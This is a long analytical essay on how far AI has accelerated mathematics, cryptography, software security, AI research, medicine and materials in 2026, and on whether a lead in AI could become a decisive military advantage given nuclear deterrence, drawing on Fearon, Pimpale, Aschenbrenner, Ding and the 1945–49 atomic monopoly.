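Record-setting methods for multiplying matrices haven't helped AI companies train models faster, because most of those found since 1969 save time only on matrices too large for any computer to hold. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind reported a more modest but more useful improvement. An AI system rewrote one of the matrix routines used to train the company's Gemini models, which made the routine 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

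#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule that limits how large this error can become.

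The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge had guided the search by moving from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. His attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI had also proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and that human experts had worked through that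 proof by October.

The proof helps code-breakers very little, even though prime numbers are important in encryption. Number theorists had long assumed the hypothesis was true and worked out what would follow from it, so anyone trying to break a code could already act on that assumption.

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he thinks it is a mistake to dwell on this, because advances in mathematics tend to lead to advances in the rest of science. He is sure that once people understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would find uses for some of them. But after two weeks of hard work, Harvey had understood only a small part of the multiplication paper, although he is one of very few people who fully understand the method it builds on. He learned what he did by questioning Claude, which seemed to take in the whole paper in a few minutes. If people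 have to understand a result before anyone can use it, the backlog of results they don't understand will now grow much faster than they can clear it. The backlog may not matter much if AI can also find the uses, though mathematicians would have less and less idea of why things work.

### Cryptography

Code-breaking is itself a strategic capability, so a mathematical discovery in this field can be close to practical use. In recent months Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, while testing models they had not released, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet have weaknesses. They confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), saying that the weaknesses were mathematical, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public.

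On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, future machines that could break much of today's encryption. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the US government's own, called for the move to those same standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, to speed up immediately. The joint statement later made clear that the NSA's announcement referred to the unpublished weaknesses, which are unrelated to Anthropic's papers and do not affect the new standards. Otto (2026) had connected the two events in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, which was a reasonable guess at the time.

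The New York Times also reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed the story on 8 December.

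By then investors were frightened. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, had plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. An American official assured Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that "bank accounts are not being drained."

Nobody outside the companies can measure how much AI sped up this research, because the companies are withholding their methods and even the exact dates of their discoveries. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the work with what human cryptographers would have needed. The amount of computing an attack would take is also not public, and a theoretical weakness may not let anyone read an encrypted message in practice. The evidence that the findings are serious comes mostly from the response to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now but will instead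 do it in the first half of 2027. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call.

Some of the urgency predates the warning. According to Otto, an executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the federal deadline for the change from 2035 to 2030. The rule that new national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January is also older than the warning. Officials had worried about quantum computers for years and were already making the change when AI gave them another reason to do so.

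The episode shows how research can move faster than the physical changes it requires. Models found the weaknesses within months, but governments and companies need years to find and replace every system that uses the old cryptography. The NSA's advice includes a step for equipment that can't be updated. New encryption also won't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded, which the agency could read if it found a practical attack.

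If such an attack exists, whoever has it holds a strategic capability that did not exist a year ago, but that advantage may not last. Two companies made discoveries of this kind separately at around the same time, and a third could too. For the same reason, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

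### Software security

AI has also made it much easier to find software flaws that attackers could exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 such flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year.

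Attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before, because the number of flaws found has roughly doubled while the share exploited has stayed near 1.4%. That share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, compared with under 700 for a total less than half that size. The steady share suggests that most of the new finds are minor or that defenders reach them first. Some of these attacks may replace others that criminals would have made anyway, so the damage need not have doubled as well.

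AI is finding software flaws faster than people can fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the software, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Volunteers maintain much open-source software in their spare time, and they have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Reviewers at the software company that doubled its output also had trouble keeping up.

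A fix also has to reach users, and attackers can make use of it before then. The researchers who used GLM-5.3 against Firefox started from fixes that Firefox's developers had already published. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if the rest of their work speeds up too, whereas an attacker needs one flaw that somebody has been slow to repair.

Formal verification could change this balance. An engineer writes a mathematical proof that a program cannot make a certain kind of mistake, instead of looking for mistakes one at a time. Such proofs used to take too much work for almost all software. The one for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries,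 which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs that made the property false.

The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because many of the new proofs cover much narrower properties. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A larger input could still crash them, and a program with no memory errors can still send a file to someone who shouldn't have it. Even so, 123 libraries in one project is a lot for a method that engineers had reserved for aircraft, railways and a few other systems where a failure could kill people.

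AI has most clearly changed a strategic capability in software security. A state that can find flaws faster has more ways into a rival's networks, and it doesn't need a factory to use them. It is harder to tell whether attackers or defenders have gained more, because criminals and intelligence services do not publish the flaws they have found.

### AI research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what AI has sped up so far. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

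In November OpenAI added estimates of how often its agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
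| Writing the code that runs and serves models | – | 25% |

The success rate for shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and the rate for longer ones nearly tripled. The last two rows vary much more than the first two. An agent that monitors a training run watches measurements and reports problems, which is tedious for a person but fairly easy to specify. Code that serves models must run quickly on thousands of chips at once, and a small mistake can slow all of them down.

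A success rate doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly, the bottleneck formula implies that research would be less than twice as fast. The actual gain would be smaller because people have to set the tasks, check the results and redo the failures. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably avoid those they expect agents to fail. On the other hand, an agent can work at night, and a researcher can run several at once and try ideas that nobody would have had time for. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than the individual measures suggest, and its researchers still decide what to work on and which results to believe.

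All this takes a lot of computing. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, but it could have used the chips to serve customers or train its next model instead. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips could not work this way, even with the same agents.

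The figures come from a company that sells such agents, although the company is more credible for having published a 25% success rate. Outside evaluators see a similar trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluation group METR, also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. This is partly because the models have improved, so tests that compare them with skilled people require those people to spend longer and longer on each task.

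AI research has the shortest path of any science from a result to its use. A better training method is software, so the company that finds it can apply it to its next model. AI research therefore matters more than any other field to the claim that AI speeds up everything else. So far, the figures show agents doing a growing share of the work under human direction, but not AI research running several times faster.

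### Medicine

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to choose the drug's target in the body and another to design the molecule. The work began in 2019, and the company had a candidate ready for safety testing after about 18 months. It estimates that this stage usually takes two and a half to four years.

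The rest has gone at nearly the usual pace. In 2025 researchers reported in *Nature Medicine* on a 12-week trial with 71 patients in China. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo lost about 20. That was encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial short. On 9 September 2026, the company dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before they approve a drug. Insilico Medicine's *Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if things go well.

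Rentosertib could therefore reach patients in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the work began. AI saved between one year and two and a half years at the start. The whole process would have taken perhaps 12 or 13 years without AI, so AI made it roughly 1.1 to 1.2 times faster overall. AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Most drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and halving the failure rate would save a company far more than designing molecules faster. One drug in Phase 3 isn't enough evidence to tell whether AI does this, and rentosertib may still fail.

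The case is also limited evidence about today's models, which are much better than those of 2019 and 2020. A drug that reaches Phase 3 now reflects the AI of six years ago, and by the time doctors can judge a molecule that a model designed in 2026, that model will be long out of date. Clinical evidence will always lag behind laboratory progress, even if AI had already transformed the early stages of drug development.

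Few drugs matter much to the balance of power between states. The main exceptions are vaccines and treatments for a pandemic or a biological attack. Governments can shorten the trials for these, as they did for Covid.

### Materials, energy, sensing and weapons

It is much harder to say how far AI has sped up these fields, which armed forces care about most. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data behind an estimate for materials that economists and newspapers had widely cited, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by the MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, had reported that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more materials after they began to use an AI tool.

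In 2023, an automated laboratory at Berkeley showed a different difficulty, that of identifying what has been made. Its robots tried to make 58 new compounds that computers had predicted, and its developers reported 41 successes in 17 days. Other chemists reviewed the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread the X-ray measurements. The robots worked fast, but someone still has to establish what a sample is before anyone can ask whether it is useful. Even a material that works in a gram-sized sample may be too expensive or too brittle for an aircraft engine.

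In energy, much of the new American work is part of the Genesis Mission, which is too recent to have produced a reactor or a power station.

Weather forecasting shows what AI can do for sensing when it has decades of records to learn from and each forecast can be checked within days. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular service alongside its physics-based one. The centre found that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Armies and navies plan around the weather, so better forecasts are useful to them.

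A navy that has recorded the sounds of the sea for decades could train a model in a similar way, but relatively few of its recordings would include what it most wants to find, a quiet modern submarine trying to hide. The navy would also keep the result secret. The same secrecy covers weapons design, so public evidence is a poor guide to what governments have achieved. In February, Pruet and colleagues still listed "when and how" AI would speed up militarily significant science among the main open questions.

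Weapons can also contain AI without AI having sped up their development. Some drones in Ukraine use AI to recognise their targets and steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. This has changed how soldiers fight, but it isn't evidence that AI accelerates research, because people designed the drones in the usual way.

### From idea to usable capability

The fields come out in the following order when those whose gains have travelled furthest towards practical use are at the top.

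| Field | Evidence of a gain | Furthest point reached | How people check a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Recorded flaws more than doubled in a year | Attackers and defenders use it daily | Run the program, or check a proof |
| Weather forecasting | Up to 20% better on some measures | In regular service since 2025 | Wait a few days for the weather |
| AI research | Agents finish 46% of 2–4 hour tasks, up from 23% | Daily use inside the laboratories | Tests for code, human judgement for ideas |
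| Cryptography | New weaknesses, details secret | Replacement of old systems has begun; no known practical attack | Mathematics and computation |
| Medicine | Early stage took 18 months instead of 2.5–4 years | Phase 3 trial, with approval possible by 2029 or 2030 | Treat patients and wait |
| Mathematics and algorithms | Century-old problems solved and old records broken | Proofs, with almost no practical use yet | A proof checker, often within hours |
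| Materials and energy | Much faster experiments in some laboratories | Samples, prototypes and newly funded projects | Make it, measure it and build it |
| Undersea sensing and weapons design | Hard to judge from public evidence | Research under way | Trials at sea or on a test range |

Mathematics has had by far the most impressive gains, but it ranks sixth. Its results are the easiest to check, though they are a long way from anything people can use. A blogger needed about four hours on an Apple computer to rebuild and recheck the proof of the November Fourier result. The top three fields need no new factories, and two of them also have quick checks for most of their work. Two conditions therefore seem to matter: fast checks, which let AI make progress in the research, and a product made of software, which lets that progress reach the world.

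The evidence so far supports the claim that AI greatly speeds up work whose results a computer can check, and helps with the parts of other fields that consist of such work. It does not support the broader claim that AI speeds up all technologies. With rentosertib, for example, AI saved time on the computer work but hardly any in the clinic. A plausible reason is that training depends on scoring a model's attempts, and a computer can score proofs far faster than a hospital can run a clinical trial. Pruet and colleagues likewise observed that progress had been "biased towards problems with a clear notion of right and wrong".

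OpenAI's own figures suggest that this pattern doesn't always hold. A computer can test code that serves models, at least for speed and correct answers, yet the agents succeeded at only a quarter of that work. A realistic test may need too many chips, or the hard part may be seeing how one change affects a very large system. The range of work that can be scored is also growing. Pruet and colleagues expect developers to find ways to score more kinds of work each year, partly with artificial training data, and weather forecasting suggests that a good archive can replace a formal proof.

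The narrower claim is still serious for governments, because breaking codes and breaking into computers are both strategic capabilities. In both, an attacker can use a computer to check immediately whether an attempt has worked, whereas a submarine designer has to wait for sea trials.

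## Whether faster progress becomes military and political power

A country that invents a weapon first still has to build enough of it, get it to the target and be willing to use it. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and those four years are the closest historical test of what a country can gain from a lead in technology.

### The American monopoly

The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behaviour in this period. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400. When President Truman learned the stockpile's true size in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", someone present recalled. The stockpile did not reach 400 until about 1951, two years after the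 first Soviet test.

Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped them, and ordered a practice attack. No crew hit the target. About half the simulated bombs fell more than three kilometres from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-sized explosion to destroy it.

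The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the United States had the equivalent of two in Germany. American planners expected Soviet troops to overrun continental Europe within two to six months. They planned for American forces to retreat, bomb Soviet industry and mobilise for a long ground war, because they did not think atomic bombs alone could win. An atomic campaign before 1949 would have done no more damage than the German invasion of 1941, which the Soviet Union had survived.

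Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again, and in peacetime he kept the stockpile out of military hands. In September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use it, but said he prayed he would never have to make that decision.

Soviet leaders worried about even a few bombs, and the American nuclear monopoly probably made them more careful. When Truman refused Stalin an occupation zone in Japan, Stalin let the matter drop. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits into the Black Sea. But the monopoly did not loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe or make Soviet diplomats more accommodating. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov took a hard line at a conference in September 1945 to show that the bomb would not intimidate his country. The monopoly also made Stalin hurry to build a bomb of his own.

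The most serious confrontation came in June 1948, when Stalin cut the road, rail and river routes from western Germany to Berlin. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade, but it may have limited how far he went. Western aircraft supplied the city, and the Soviets could have disrupted the flights by jamming radar. They chose not to, and Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air routes. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. His caution fits a fear of American bombs, although there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed that risk during the crisis.

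The American nuclear advantage was greater after the monopoly ended than during it. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, and the Soviet Union had few ways of reaching American cities. Some American officers had argued for attacking while this was still the case. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes President Eisenhower's reason for rejecting such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

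### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage that would let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder could then create what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom distinguishes having such an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, includes willingness in his definition, because a capability that a country would never use can hardly be decisive. By that standard, the United States did not have a decisive advantage even in 1953.

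A reading group on Bostrom's book discussed how large the lead would have to be (KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*). One estimate was that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. That output would be worth $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world economy at the time. He also thought that a company that powerful would be more likely to lose its assets to someone else's army than to conquer anyone. Budgets are much larger now. Google is spending about $200 billion on buildings and equipment this year, so a 50-fold gain would reach the same $10 trillion. A government, unlike a company, also has its own army to protect what it builds.

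Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who forecast a government AGI project, focuses on states. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. A country with a small lead in AI would then have a large lead in nearly every kind of weapon. He illustrates the effect of such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991, when he thinks the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but in a ground war that lasted 100 hours it lost more than 3,000 tanks, while the coalition lost 31.

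Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI makes military technology advance ten times faster, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace. For a six-month lead to equal 25 years, AI would have to make progress 50 times faster.

The Gulf War also shows that victory takes more than better technology. The coalition had spent many years turning its technology into stocks of weapons and trained crews. It then spent five months moving them to the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground war began. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition aimed only to free Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

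For a lead in AI to become a decisive strategic advantage, five things have to be true:

1. AI greatly speeds up the development of weapons and sensors as well as mathematics and software.
2. Rivals do not copy the AI before the leader has made use of it.
3. The leader can turn new designs into working forces before rivals respond.
4. Rivals have no affordable way to cancel the advantage, such as the threat of nuclear retaliation.
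5. The leader is willing to use the advantage, or rivals believe it is, and winning gives it lasting control.

In the late 1940s the United States had an atomic bomb design that no other country had yet built, but it had few working weapons and little wish to use them. Military superiority doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

### Why nuclear deterrence is hard to escape

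A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its own weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. Planners call this a second-strike capability. To avoid devastating retaliation, the attacker must destroy nearly all of the country's weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of the remaining ones from reaching their targets.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make either of these reliable. He begins with North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless it had a powerful ally. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States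 has thousands more warheads. So even if AI made one country enormously richer than its rivals, that country could not safely invade those that had nuclear weapons.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

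#### A plan that nobody can test

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. Fearon contrasts this with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex, but engineers can test and correct it. AI might produce a better simulation of a first strike, but nobody could check the simulation against real results.

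An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one weapon may still fail to destroy them all. If it has the same chance p of destroying each of n weapons, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all of 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
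| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real attempts to find each submarine would not be independent, because they would rely on the same sensors. The attacker might find every submarine if its sensors could see through the ocean, or none if the defender had discovered how to fool them. The attacker would still risk losing its cities if it misjudged which was true.

#### Cheap countermeasures

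Fearon's other main reason is that the defender can respond, often without advanced AI. It can build decoys, or choose routes and timings at random, which no level of intelligence can predict without further information. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improved greatly, it could use weapons that avoid them, such as Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is already developing. In an extreme case, a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers do with drugs.

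Fearon accepts that AI could improve an attacker's chances somewhat, and that the resulting arms race could be expensive and dangerous. Early users could also gain a good deal against countries without nuclear weapons, or over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for example, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a few dozen more rely on a nuclear-armed ally. A lead in AI could therefore give a country a lot of power over the rest of the world without making it safe from its strongest rivals.

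### What if the attacker's weapons become much cheaper?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, June 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do: prevent the victim from launching on detecting the attack, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks these have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment to about a tenth.

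His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a dollar of the other's spending. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten times as much as its opponent, so it loses the competition. Pimpale supposes that AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. The country with better AI could then afford to keep adding interceptors.

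That example depends on interceptors becoming 100 times cheaper. The tenfold reduction Pimpale forecasts would lower their price to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal.

Even a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate how much of their spending AI might replace. Research and development takes 28–48%, administration and sales take 21–22%, and making and launching the product takes 31–51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the cost of making and launching the product by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Part of that cost is also mental work, and some purchased components are expensive mainly because of the engineering behind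 them. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A tenfold reduction is therefore possible, but only if AI transforms manufacturing and supply as well as design.

The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival six months behind in AI would soon be able to design cheaper missiles and decoys too. So Pimpale's scenario requires a gap much larger than the few months between Chinese and American models in 2026, or one that grows because AI speeds up AI research.

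Pimpale is more persuasive about Fearon's countermeasures. Each costs money and takes time, and a much poorer or slower country might not keep up. A few extra submarines would take years to build, and the attacker might need less time to build the means of finding them.

### Submarines, launchers and command networks

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined these possibilities in a *Foreign Affairs* article and in an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded for 80,000 Hours in November 2025. They think that AI could improve an attacker's chances of success but that near-certainty would still be extremely hard to achieve.

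Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy explains that seawater blocks most of the radiation that radar uses, so navies mainly listen for sound. Modern submarines make so little noise that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but a defender could add false ones, for example by playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. He says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so victory could be meaningless if the attacker missed one submarine.

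Pimpale proposes other ways to find submarines. A moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake that satellite radar can detect, and pulses of light at certain frequencies can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. A captain might avoid detection by moving slowly, going deeper or waiting under cloud. Underwater drones that follow a submarine would be harder to avoid. West Point's Modern War Institute reports that Chinese analysts have suggested using large groups of these drones to track American missile submarines as they pass through narrow waters, where there is much less ocean to search. But drones could also help the defender by imitating a submarine's sound and leading the pursuers away.

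Mobile missile launchers are probably more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and AI is good at finding known objects in such data. China makes its launchers easier to recognize by displaying them at parades in Beijing. Lalwani lists simple ways to hide launchers, including netting over roads, dummy vehicles and moving at night. Britain, France and the United States do not use mobile launchers, so this weakness mainly concerns Russia and China.

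An attacker might instead try to cut leaders off from their weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to do this. A bunker 700 metres underground protects a president from bombs but doesn't protect the digital networks that carry the launch order. But nobody could test the malware on the real networks beforehand, and Fearon points out that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. He suggests protecting communications with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026 are a reason to worry about the encryption, but no mathematical method can break a code that is truly random, at least as long as the message, and used only once.

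Cutting the network may not prevent retaliation anyway. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that would pass launch authority to lower ranks if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership.

Missile defence would have to stop any weapons that survived. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted. That was an excellent result against conventional weapons, but the same rate against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through. Pimpale expects AI to make it affordable to keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. At any moment most of these would be above the wrong part of the Earth, so a country would need many interceptors for each missile it expected. They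 also could not stop a torpedo or a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

#### Windows of vulnerability

For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than the defender can adapt. If so, the defender may be vulnerable for a year or two, even if it could restore its deterrent later. Rivals would have time to respond to tens of thousands of interceptors or a network of sensors across the ocean floor, because these would be visible long before they were ready. But an intelligence agency could suddenly and secretly get better at analysing the data it already has.

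A rival would also have trouble knowing how advanced the other side's AI was. In September 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet atomic test within days. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent sign when someone first runs a superintelligence.

Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that AI would let a country confidently disarm a major nuclear power. It is less reassuring about a short period when one side's weapons are unusually exposed and a frightened or reckless leader has to decide what to do. A president who learned that AI had located 95% of China's roughly 600 warheads would still face about 30 that it had missed. Few leaders would attack in that situation, but the Chinese government might not want to rely on such restraint, and it could put its forces on higher alert or try to sabotage the American AI project.

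### Power through adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology shifts the balance of power toward the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it or makes the best version. This spread usually takes decades and depends less on a few brilliant scientists than on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry.

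Ding tests this against an older theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. He looks at three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain from the late 18th century.** The older theory emphasises industries such as cotton. Ding emphasises the spread of iron machinery through many industries, and Britain's large supply of mechanics who could build, install and repair it.
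- **The United States before the First World War.** Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. But American factories made wider use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power.
- **Japan in the late 20th century.** Japanese companies came to dominate consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. It did not. Ding's explanation is that American businesses adopted computers more widely and had more trained people to make use of them.

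If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best model could still lose ground to another whose factories, hospitals and armed forces made better use of a slightly worse model. A six-month lead would matter little over a process that lasts 30 years.

But there are only three cases, and they concern economic strength over long periods, so they cannot rule out a sudden military advantage. AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do part of the adaptation itself. A model can write the software that connects it to a company's records and answer employees' questions about how to use it, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory or teach its workers. The software company that doubled its output in ten months used AI for much of the extra reviewing this created. Older organisations with physical equipment will probably take longer to adapt.

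In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz describes AI as an enabling technology, more like the internal combustion engine than a weapon. The engine made tanks, trucks and aircraft possible, but it didn't give one country a single decisive device. Armies had to work out how to use the new machines. In 1940 the French and British had roughly as many tanks in the west as Germany, and some French tanks had better guns and armour. But the Germans concentrated their tanks, gave them radios and coordinated them with aircraft, and France fell in six weeks.

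Horowitz adds that companies develop much of AI for ordinary customers, which helps it spread and makes a lead harder to keep. A country whose armed forces reorganise around AI could then gain more than the country that invented the methods. This describes AI in 2026 well, except for the unreleased models that companies keep for their own research.

General-purpose technologies can still produce extreme differences in power, because gradual adoption protects only the countries that take part in it. Pruet and colleagues give the examples of steamships and quinine, a treatment for malaria, which greatly extended the military reach of European empires in the 19th century. Neither was a weapon, and both spread gradually within Europe, but this did not protect the people the Europeans conquered.

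### Gradual and abrupt gains

How AI's abilities grow with computing power partly determines whether it behaves more like Ding's machinery or Aschenbrenner's superintelligence. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, describe two cases. In the gradual case, each increase in resources makes AI somewhat better, so a country slightly behind is only slightly weaker. In the abrupt case, a small increase takes the leader past a threshold and gives it abilities that a slightly smaller project lacks entirely.

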